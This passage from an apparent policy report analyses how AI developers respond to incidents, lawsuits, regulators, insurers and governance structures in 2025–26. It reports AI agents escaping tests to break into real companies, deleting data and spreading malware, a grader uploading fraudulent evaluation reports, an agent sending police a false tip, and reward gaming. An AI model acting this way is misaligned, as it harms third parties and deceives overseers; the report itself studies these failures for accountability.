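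By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The most recent of the 19 published incidents was on 6 October, when an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. OpenAI disclosed it within ten days, compared with 83 days for the Medicare breach. The company had probably become faster at finding misconduct but had not stopped it.

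Openness can also count against a developer. When Wijk and colleagues investigated OpenAI, they worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They acknowledged that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

### A rival's disclosure

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to begin a review of 141,006 runs of its own tests two days later, on 23 July. By the next day, it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic announced them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

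According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them with access. In one incident, a model mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, an unreleased model broke into a company's application and stopped when it realised the target was real.

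Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January. The company found it in August while gathering records for an outside investigation that it had asked METR to conduct and that had not yet properly begun. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's explanation changed as well. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. It withdrew that view in its September assessment, where it said it now thought the models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless about the damage. This affects the remedy, because an open internet connection is simple to close, while a reckless model needs different training and may be reckless elsewhere. In a simulation based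 on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic found that this kind of biased reasoning had been declining across its models, so publicity cannot explain all of the improvement.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company did in the month after its announcement. It paused hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of their training. It built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test. It asked outside testers to isolate their systems, state plainly which targets are off limits, and check that every task can be solved.

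Some of Anthropic's most expensive precautions came before the discoveries in July. In February it threw away three days of training after noticing that a model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its main training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as rewarding cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. No public scandal had prompted these steps. By Anthropic's own account, they missed testing, especially tests run by outside partners. The July discoveries therefore directed an existing effort to testing, which is a smaller effect than a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest.

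### Pictures of people who never used Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI made the chatbot Grok and owned the social network X. From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes of children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. The estimate doesn't distinguish real people from invented ones.

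Victims and journalists complained at once, but investors still funded xAI. On 6 January 2026 the company announced that it had raised $20 billion, more than its target. The investors had presumably agreed to most of this before the scandal, so the sum is a poor measure of their reaction to it.

xAI's first substantial restriction, on 9 January, limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. This made abusers easier to identify, but it also turned a harmful feature into something that people had to pay for. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on the 12th. On the 14th, the day California's attorney general announced another, X said that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

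The order of events suggests that governments had more influence than customers, some of whom wanted the feature. Indonesia and Malaysia later restored access after the company gave them assurances. But when Reuters journalists tested Grok after the new restrictions, it still produced sexualised pictures in most of their first set of attempts, including when they told it that the person had not consented.

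### When a regulator can stop the product

Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, needed California's permission to operate. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It judged the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting how safe they were. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate found that its staff had tried to show officials a video of the crash but had not told them about the dragging.

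Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 of them to change the software. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. Three authorities later imposed fines totaling about $2 million, which was trivial compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the business. The suspension hurt far more because it took the cars off the streets before any court had assessed damages, regardless of whether passengers minded. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the service would need.

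The pedestrian was a third party, yet her injury hurt Cruise more than any of the accidents in 2025 and 2026 appears to have hurt an AI developer. Permits are a crude way to correct a company, however. Cruise changed its software but never resumed its driverless taxi service, so the public didn't get a safer version of it. A similar permit for selling AI models would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. The regulator would have needed authority over testing as well as sales.

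### Holding back without an accident

Developers also decide how cautious to be before anyone has been harmed. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause that had applied whatever its competitors did. No accident had shown the promise to be mistaken, but competition had made it harder to keep. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model behave the same way when the danger is high, since each wants to stop only if the other does.

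Nine months later Anthropic did slow down alone, though only slightly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. But the announcement came twelve days after the statement calling Anthropic unsafe was published, and after a summer of accidents across the industry, so outside criticism may still have played a part.

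A six-week delay to all of Anthropic's future profits would cost shareholders about $16 billion, by the same calculation that put a three-month delay at $35 billion. The true cost is probably much smaller, because Anthropic kept selling its existing models and continued its smaller-scale research.

The benefit may be small too. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Such a forecast depends heavily on its assumptions, but a six-week delay at one company could plausibly gain only a few days overall, because rivals keep working and the company can use the time for other research. The delay could still be worthwhile if it made Anthropic's own model safer, which the forecast doesn't measure.

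The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so Moonshot can't monitor how people use it or withdraw it after an accident. Changing what a model learns is one of the few precautions that developers of open-weight models can take.

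Moonshot's choice mainly protects strangers, and some customers would have preferred the higher score. It doesn't seem to have damaged the model's standing, since Kimi K3.1 Pro led a general ranking of open-weight models in early December. But Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33%, and still released a model that was much better at hacking.

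### The cases nobody hears about

Companies that respond to public incidents may not fix the causes of hidden ones. For example, if AI systems caused 100 incidents, 20 became public, and companies fixed the causes of 15 of those, they would have addressed 75% of the public incidents but only 15% of the total. The real proportions are unknown, but even victims can miss a break-in, as two of the organisations that Claude attacked did.

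Counting incidents also makes companies that disclose more look more dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic appear so often here partly because they searched millions or billions of records and published what they found.

A company's stated reason for a change may not be the real one, either. A developer preparing to sell shares has reason to present a forced repair as a matter of conscience. It may also blame an accident for a delay that it needed for technical reasons. Dates can rule out some explanations, as with the lawsuit that came after GPT-5, but they can't settle the rest. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done in August 2026 if Hugging Face had never caught the intruder. The last column of the table is therefore a judgement about the likeliest pressure:

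| Case | Who suffered | Who discovered it | Cost to the company | What changed | Likeliest pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Users | Expert testers had doubts; users complained after release | Embarrassment; no visible loss of customers | Withdrawal within days; new tests; a less agreeable model in August | Public ridicule, then reports of harm; demand for engagement pushed the other way |
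| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Another company, also a partner | Hugging Face | Paused training and delayed research | Better isolation, monitoring and grading | Publicity, criticism from the industry, and OpenAI's own security |
| Medicare breach and OpenAI's other disclosures, 2026 | Mostly third parties | OpenAI, often months later | Political anger; a possible new law | Regular publication of incidents; faster disclosure | The Hugging Face break-in and its aftermath |
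| Anthropic's four test incidents, 2026 | Third parties | Anthropic | Paused tests and some training | Live monitoring; rules for outside testers | A rival's disclosure |
| Grok's sexualised images, 2025–26 | Mostly third parties | Victims, other users and journalists | Temporary bans and investigations; funding continued | Limits on editing photographs, with gaps | Governments |
| Cruise crash, 2023 | A pedestrian | Known at once; the dragging emerged later | Loss of permits, then closure of the taxi service | Software recall; new leadership | A regulator's suspension |
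| Anthropic drops its pause promise, 2026 | No known victim | Does not apply | Criticism | A weaker commitment | Competition |
| Anthropic delays training, 2026 | No known victim | Does not apply | At least six weeks' delay | More time for security and alignment | Uncertain; Amodei said no incident prompted it |
| Moonshot removes cyberattack data, 2026 | No known victim | Does not apply | 9.5 points on a hacking test | A less capable hacking model | Uncertain; Moonshot's aim was to limit misuse |

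## Lawsuits, government orders and insurance

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the crash, before any court had considered it. Courts usually take years, but they can order a company to pay people who never bought anything from it. If investors and insurers expect such payments, the company can bear the cost long before a verdict. By December 2026, individuals and governments had filed dozens of lawsuits against AI developers over harm from their systems. But the largest sums so far came from Meta and concerned its social networks.

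### What a claimant has to prove

Most claims for accidental injury rest on negligence. The claimant must show that the company owed them reasonable care, that it failed to take that care, and that this failure caused a foreseeable injury. In a product liability claim, the claimant must show that a defect in the product caused the injury. The defect might be a missing warning, or a dangerous design when a safer one was practical. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay for any injuries the animal causes.

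Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for her to come off her anti-seizure medicine. To prove negligence, they would have to show that OpenAI should have foreseen such advice, that a reasonable developer would have prevented it, and that their daughter died because she followed it. A transcript could prove what ChatGPT told her, but not what a reasonable developer would have done, because the industry has no settled standard for how often a chatbot may give a dangerous answer. The parents also allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. If a court accepted that comparison, it might apply the standard it uses for doctors.

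Proof is even harder when an AI system acts by itself. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they aren't legal persons. The user can say that the request was innocent, and the developer can say that it sells a general tool with many lawful uses. American product liability rules are also difficult to apply because they were written mainly for physical goods.

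Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine how an AI system behaved and trace that behaviour to the people who built and used it. Courts would treat the goals the system pursued as a substitute for intent, its predictions as a substitute for foresight, and its safeguards as a substitute for the care its makers took. This is not existing law, and it would work only if the developer had kept the relevant records.

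### Suits over harm to users

The first wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT came in August 2025. Just over a year later, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a summary of a report by the newsletter Platformer. The campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states sued on 14 October.

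The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they weren't, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states say that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

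The states are relying mainly on consumer protection law, so they can win by showing that OpenAI misled the public about its product. They don't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, as a bereaved family would. Such laws also often set a penalty for each violation, so the total can grow with the number of customers.

But a penalty for misleading claims only partly penalizes harm. OpenAI could reduce its exposure by making ChatGPT safer, but promising less about its safety would also work and would be cheaper. According to the Platformer summary, OpenAI will probably argue in its defence that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers as speech, that the people harmed were already in crisis, and that it has added strong protections.

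Some of those protections followed lawsuits closely. OpenAI announced parental controls in September 2025, about a week after the first wrongful-death suit. It introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards, in August 2026, two months after Florida sued and the same month Meta settled similar claims. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with them in November 2025, after several families had sued. Journalists and regulators were also pressing both companies, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. Still, most of them protect minors, the group for whom courts and state officials had shown the most concern.

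Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states are asking for penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT. Some also want the courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless the company can show that the AI is aligned with human values. A court that granted this request would be deciding how AI research may proceed in a case that began with claims about a consumer product.

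### What Meta paid, and for what

In August 2026, Meta reached a $17 billion settlement with states that had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children, hiding the dangers, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, according to Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Four states had taken Meta to trial, and the company settled eight days in, without admitting wrongdoing. Meta also trains AI models, but the settlement wasn't about them.

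The $17 billion in headlines about Meta's settlement is a maximum. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta guaranteed $12 billion and will owe the other $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and comparable payments. Some accounts, including *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), give $18 billion. That figure includes a separate deal with Texas, as *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) explains.

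New Mexico went to court instead. A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about child safety, and a judge added $567 million. The state then won far more in a data privacy case, according to Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*. Meta had $201 billion in revenue in 2025, about $550 million a day:

| What Meta owes | Amount | Share of 2025 revenue | Days of revenue |
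|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, child safety | $0.942 billion | 0.5% | 2 |
| Texas settlement | $1 billion | 0.5% | 2 |
| Multistate settlement, guaranteed | $12 billion | 6% | 22 |
| Multistate settlement, maximum | $17.1 billion | 8.5% | 31 |
| New Mexico, data privacy | $25 billion | 12% | 45 |

One state with about two million people won more than the total that 47 states had settled for. A company would have had great difficulty estimating L in advance. Meta told the court that penalties in the multistate trial could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought that very unlikely. The chance of an enormous verdict may have contributed more to the settlement than the most likely verdict did.

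Whether $17 billion is enough to deter depends on what the disputed features earned. If, hypothetically, they added 2% to Meta's revenue, that would be $4 billion a year at the 2025 level. Meta settled five years after newspapers reported in 2021 that it knew Instagram could harm teenagers. Over those five years, the features would have brought in $20 billion, more than the maximum settlement. If the payments run over ten years, as Voss (2026) says in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, they would be less than 1% of annual revenue.

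The product changes required by the settlement may matter more than the money. Meta must limit teenagers' use at night, hide the number of likes by default, offer a feed that isn't personalised and, within a year, be able to tell children, teenagers and adults apart. An independent auditor has access to its staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it. But the settlement doesn't restrict infinite scroll, and the public probably won't see the audits.

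Meta also agreed to block teenagers for longer at night and tighten the daily limit if its rivals accept similar rules. Companies in some of the race models likewise hold back only if the others do. Keller criticises this arrangement, in which a company pays state officials to impose rules on its competitors, and says she found no precedent for it. She also objects that such deals let governments obtain restrictions that the First Amendment would stop them from enacting, and that the affected users have no chance to challenge them.

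### A defendant without money

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The accounts suggest that the company failed mainly for reasons other than legal action over its harms.

Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users but earned very little from them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the court documents. Total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, while computing power alone cost $10 million a month in 2025. By August 2026, after cutting staff and switching to cheaper models, the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI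 Don't Work*, reports that by the company's account, legal costs contributed to the collapse, but the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families on undisclosed terms. Later claimants are in a worse position, because Disney's agreed $20 million licence payment covers little more than two months of losses and secured lenders are usually paid before people with injury claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a large group of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address child safety and privacy. They reserved the right to object, so a buyer may have to accept safety conditions even if no money is left for damages.

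### Suits on behalf of strangers

Few of these cases help people who never used the product. But British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge in which the victims were third parties. Iowa's complaint includes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face. It alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI can't blame a customer, since it ran the agents itself and has admitted that they carried out the attack. The company's publications about the warnings it missed could also help California show that the attack was foreseeable.

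Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). An order issued in advance would address a risk that damages can't deter, a catastrophe that leaves nobody to collect them, and it would bind five competitors at once. But the nonprofits are asking a judge to halt a huge industry because of harm that hasn't happened, and the order wouldn't reach developers in China.

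No court had ruled on OpenAI's or Anthropic's responsibility in any of the cases below:

| Case | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Private suits against OpenAI, from August 2025 | Deaths, delusions and other harm to users | Filed |
| Families against Character.AI and Google | Suicide and self-harm by young users | Settled in January 2026 |
| Florida against OpenAI, June 2026 | Harm to users | Filed |
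| Subscribers against four developers, September 2026 | Alleged agreement to slow AI down | Filed |
| British Columbia against OpenAI, September 2026 | School shooting | Filed |
| Eight states against OpenAI, October 2026 | Misleading safety claims, harm to users, children's data | Filed |
| Nonprofits against five developers, November 2026 | Danger from more advanced AI | Filed |
| California against OpenAI, November 2026 | Hugging Face break-in | Filed |
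| 51 attorneys general against Meta | Design of Facebook and Instagram, children's data | Settled in August 2026 |
| Texas against Meta | Child safety on social media | Settled in August 2026 |
| New Mexico against Meta, two cases | Child safety; data privacy | Decided for the state |

### The case for strict liability

Kahn wrote in October 2026 that strict liability for AI companies was gaining support after the summer's accidents. Strict liability is attractive mainly because claimants would no longer have to prove that the developer was careless, and the developer holds most of the evidence on that question.

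Strict liability would also affect how much risky work a developer does, not just how carefully it does that work. Suppose that each test of a model's hacking ability is worth $30,000 to a developer and, even with reasonable safeguards, does an average of $50,000 of harm to outsiders. Under negligence, a developer that uses those safeguards owes nothing, so it can run as many tests as it likes. Under strict liability, each test costs the developer more than it is worth, so it will stop testing. That is a good result unless the tests also protect the public. If each test also gave outsiders $40,000 worth of better security, its total benefit would exceed its harm, but strict liability would still discourage it.

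One objection is that strict liability might not work. Claimants would still have to notice the harm, trace it to a developer, and prove that its system was the cause. In the first invented example, a $30 million precaution would prevent $100 million of harm. Suppose that a claimant who has traced the harm wins 30% of the time under negligence and 90% under strict liability, and that damages equal the harm. Leaving out reputational loss, the developer's expected bill is:

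| Chance that someone notices and traces the harm | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| One in five | $6 million | $18 million |
| Certain | $30 million | $90 million |

Strict liability triples the bill in both rows, but with poor tracing the precaution still costs more than it saves. Better tracing does more here than strict liability to make the precaution worthwhile, and the two together do the most.

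Kahn also mentions the worry that strict liability could curtail open-weight models, which developers can't monitor or withdraw and often give away. The liability formula of Choi and colleagues gives this objection some support. It implies that if users of a free model gain 99 times as much as its developer earns, the developer should pay for only 1% of the harm. Making the developer pay for all of it could keep a useful model off the market. But strict liability would be meant to keep out models that mostly help criminals. Enforcement would also be uneven, because American courts can reach American developers more easily than Chinese ones.

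The third objection is that if a developer must pay for whatever a travel agency's chatbot does, it may decide to sell travel advice itself, so that it controls the risk and keeps all the profit. Kahn lists this as a drawback, and it could reduce competition. But it might also make the chatbot safer, because the developer would no longer share the gain from safety with a deployer. If the developer kept selling to deployers, Tsoy's result on shifted liability would apply, and strict liability would help only to the extent that it made somebody pay for harm that nobody pays for now.

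### Insurers as inspectors

Insurance can turn a rare future loss into a yearly bill. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident. If an insurer charged only enough to cover its expected claims, the premium would be $10 million a year. If isolating the developer's tests halved the risk, the premium would fall to $5 million, so isolation that cost $3 million a year would save the developer $2 million a year even if no accident happened.

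A well-informed developer with enough money would have bought the isolation anyway, because it would otherwise bear the loss itself. Once it has insurance, it may even take less care, since someone else will pay. Economists call this moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout asks when insurers can reduce harm in spite of it. They have several ways to try:

- They can charge careless companies more, and leave every company to pay the first part of a loss.
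- They can inspect a company before and during the policy.
- They can make cover conditional on certain precautions, and refuse to pay if the company ignored them.
- They can exclude some risks or turn a customer away.
- They can fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws, because fewer accidents mean fewer claims.

Insurers don't always do this well. Trout notes that critics have found them underpricing risks to win business, failing to coordinate, and encouraging customers to comply only on paper or hide information. He expects insurers to help least when a product injures its own buyers, because the market already gives companies some reason to prevent that. He thinks they could help most with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders.

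Trout's summary of what goes wrong in frontier AI cites the upfront cost of safety research that competitors can copy, the race for market share, and overconfidence in a young industry full of start-ups. He adds that a serious accident would damage every developer's reputation, so each has too little reason to prevent one. His summary doesn't include the textbook reason for compulsory insurance, which is that companies may be unable to pay for the harm they do.

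The largest AI companies appear able to pay for ordinary lawsuits. Anthropic had roughly $210 billion after its share sale, although it has committed to spend several times that amount on computing power. It could pay a settlement as large as Meta's and keep more than 90% of its money. Smaller companies can be in a much weaker position, as Character.AI shows. But even $210 billion is only about 4% of the damage from the $5 trillion cyberattack that Ball imagined, so no AI company could cover a catastrophe of that size.

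Trout proposes that governments require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes with a single specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own jointly. Each developer would then have a financial reason to watch the others. He would bar a developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owned, since it would be inspecting itself. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the conclusion, though the company didn't fund the research.

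Existing insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If an insurer adds one to a business's general liability policy, that policy does not cover injuries or damage that the technology causes. Developers can buy some specialised cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of what New Mexico won from Meta over child safety.

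A blanket exclusion gives developers little guidance because it denies cover to careful and careless companies alike. If insurers charged them different premiums instead, each company could see what its precautions were worth. An exclusion may still help indirectly if a hospital or bank that can't insure an AI product waits for a safer one. Insurers can't set good prices until they have some idea how often accidents happen and how much courts will award, and in 2026 they knew little about either.

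### Orders from Washington

The American government can act faster than courts or insurers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July. Around the same time, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had described early government access to new models as voluntary, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

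Anthropic's revenue that quarter was about $127 million a day, judging by its later growth figures. If the two models had earned all of it, 19 days without them would have cost Anthropic about $2.4 billion. The actual loss must be much lower, since Anthropic kept selling its other models. Still, the order took effect immediately, while any damages from the suits against OpenAI may be years away.

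Fast government orders are useful as feedback only if companies know what they did wrong. In November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A developer that can't tell what will trigger an order may become more cautious in general, or it may focus on staying on good terms with officials.

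Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither did much damage, since the police system treated the tip as spam and the agent left the visa forms incomplete, but Anthropic did not tell the governments involved until months later. In October, the White House ordered Anthropic and other leading developers to disclose all such incidents immediately and help repair any damage. In the formula for the expected cost of harm, the order raises d and a rather than the penalty. Its effect depends on developers' honesty, because the companies still search their own records.

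### The legal risk of slowing down

AI developers can also be sued over caution. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development.

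Antitrust law forbids such agreements because customers usually lose when rivals agree to produce less or delay better products. American law lets successful claimants collect three times their losses. The suit may fail, since similar public statements don't normally amount to an agreement. The risk still matters because, in the models of Fudenberg and Koh, each company holds back only if it is confident that the other will, and the most direct way for them to gain that confidence is to talk to each other.

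Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies could use guidance to learn which conversations are legally safe, but subscribers could normally still sue. A company that slows down alone, as Anthropic did in November, avoids the antitrust problem, but its competitors can carry on.

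## How money and control can shield companies from correction

Shareholders who dislike how a company behaves can usually sell their shares or vote for different directors. Anthropic's public shareholders can sell, but their votes have almost no effect. When the company went public in November 2026, it used a version of dual-class stock, which lets a company sell shares widely while a small group, usually the founders, keeps most of the votes. Such arrangements are common in the industry. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

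### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist | Yes |
| F (one share) | A holding company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
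| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors. Even if all public shareholders voted together, the founders would outvote them, and the company warns in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". If most of the founders can't agree, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders' share of the vote disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

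Anthropic's founders control much more of the company than they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, so together they own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of that, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and 50.1% of the general vote. If an accident then destroyed $100 billion of the company's value, the founders would lose about $2 billion. The other owners would lose about $98 billion and couldn't outvote them. But with a small stake, the founders would also lose less by being cautious. If a three-month delay cost shareholders $35 billion, as in the earlier calculation, the founders would lose about $700 million.

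The trust is supposed to prevent Anthropic's founders from running the company as they please. It has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. The existing trustees, who include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, choose new ones. The trust elects a majority of the board, and those directors could in principle replace the chief executive.

It is harder to say whether they could do so in practice. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four board seats also needs an additional approval. The trust's lawyers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of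 stockholders could override the trustees. They described this as a safeguard for stockholders and said that the required majority would grow over time. Those terms are three years old, and the agreement that governs the trust was still not public in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), so outsiders could not check how hard the trust would be to dismantle.

### OpenAI's nonprofit parent

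A board's legal power to fire a chief executive can be hard to use, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023. They fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, led to the firing, so investors did not overturn a safety decision. But a board that blocked a dangerous release could face a similar revolt, particularly if the release would have raised the value of employees' shares.

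In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the business and owns 26% of it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the terms that OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general. The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.

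The Foundation formally has more power than Anthropic's trust, which elects only four of seven directors. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make clear who makes the final decision to release a powerful but dangerous model. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a deputy normally decides whether a model is safe enough, and the committee would have to intervene.

The Foundation's independence is more doubtful. Many of its directors also sit on the board of the business, and Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit this problem. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the business's board as a non-voting observer. The Foundation also has a 26% stake in the business, so if halting a release lowered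 OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the Foundation would lose $2.6 billion that it could have given to charity. It would also bear 26% of the loss from an accident. Anthropic's trust has no such stake, so neither loss would reduce its wealth.

### Protection for safety or for managers

The case for shielding managers is that investors may push them in the wrong direction. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much money that the directors' duty to shareholders required them to sell, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the public.

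This argument is stronger for AI than for most industries because AI investors marked Anthropic down when its growth slowed, and there is little sign that they penalise harm to strangers. A company that takes power away from such investors mostly protects itself from pressure to grow, and loses little corrective feedback on safety. Anthropic's founders could postpone training a model in November without worrying that shareholders would replace them, although shareholders might have tolerated the six-week delay anyway.

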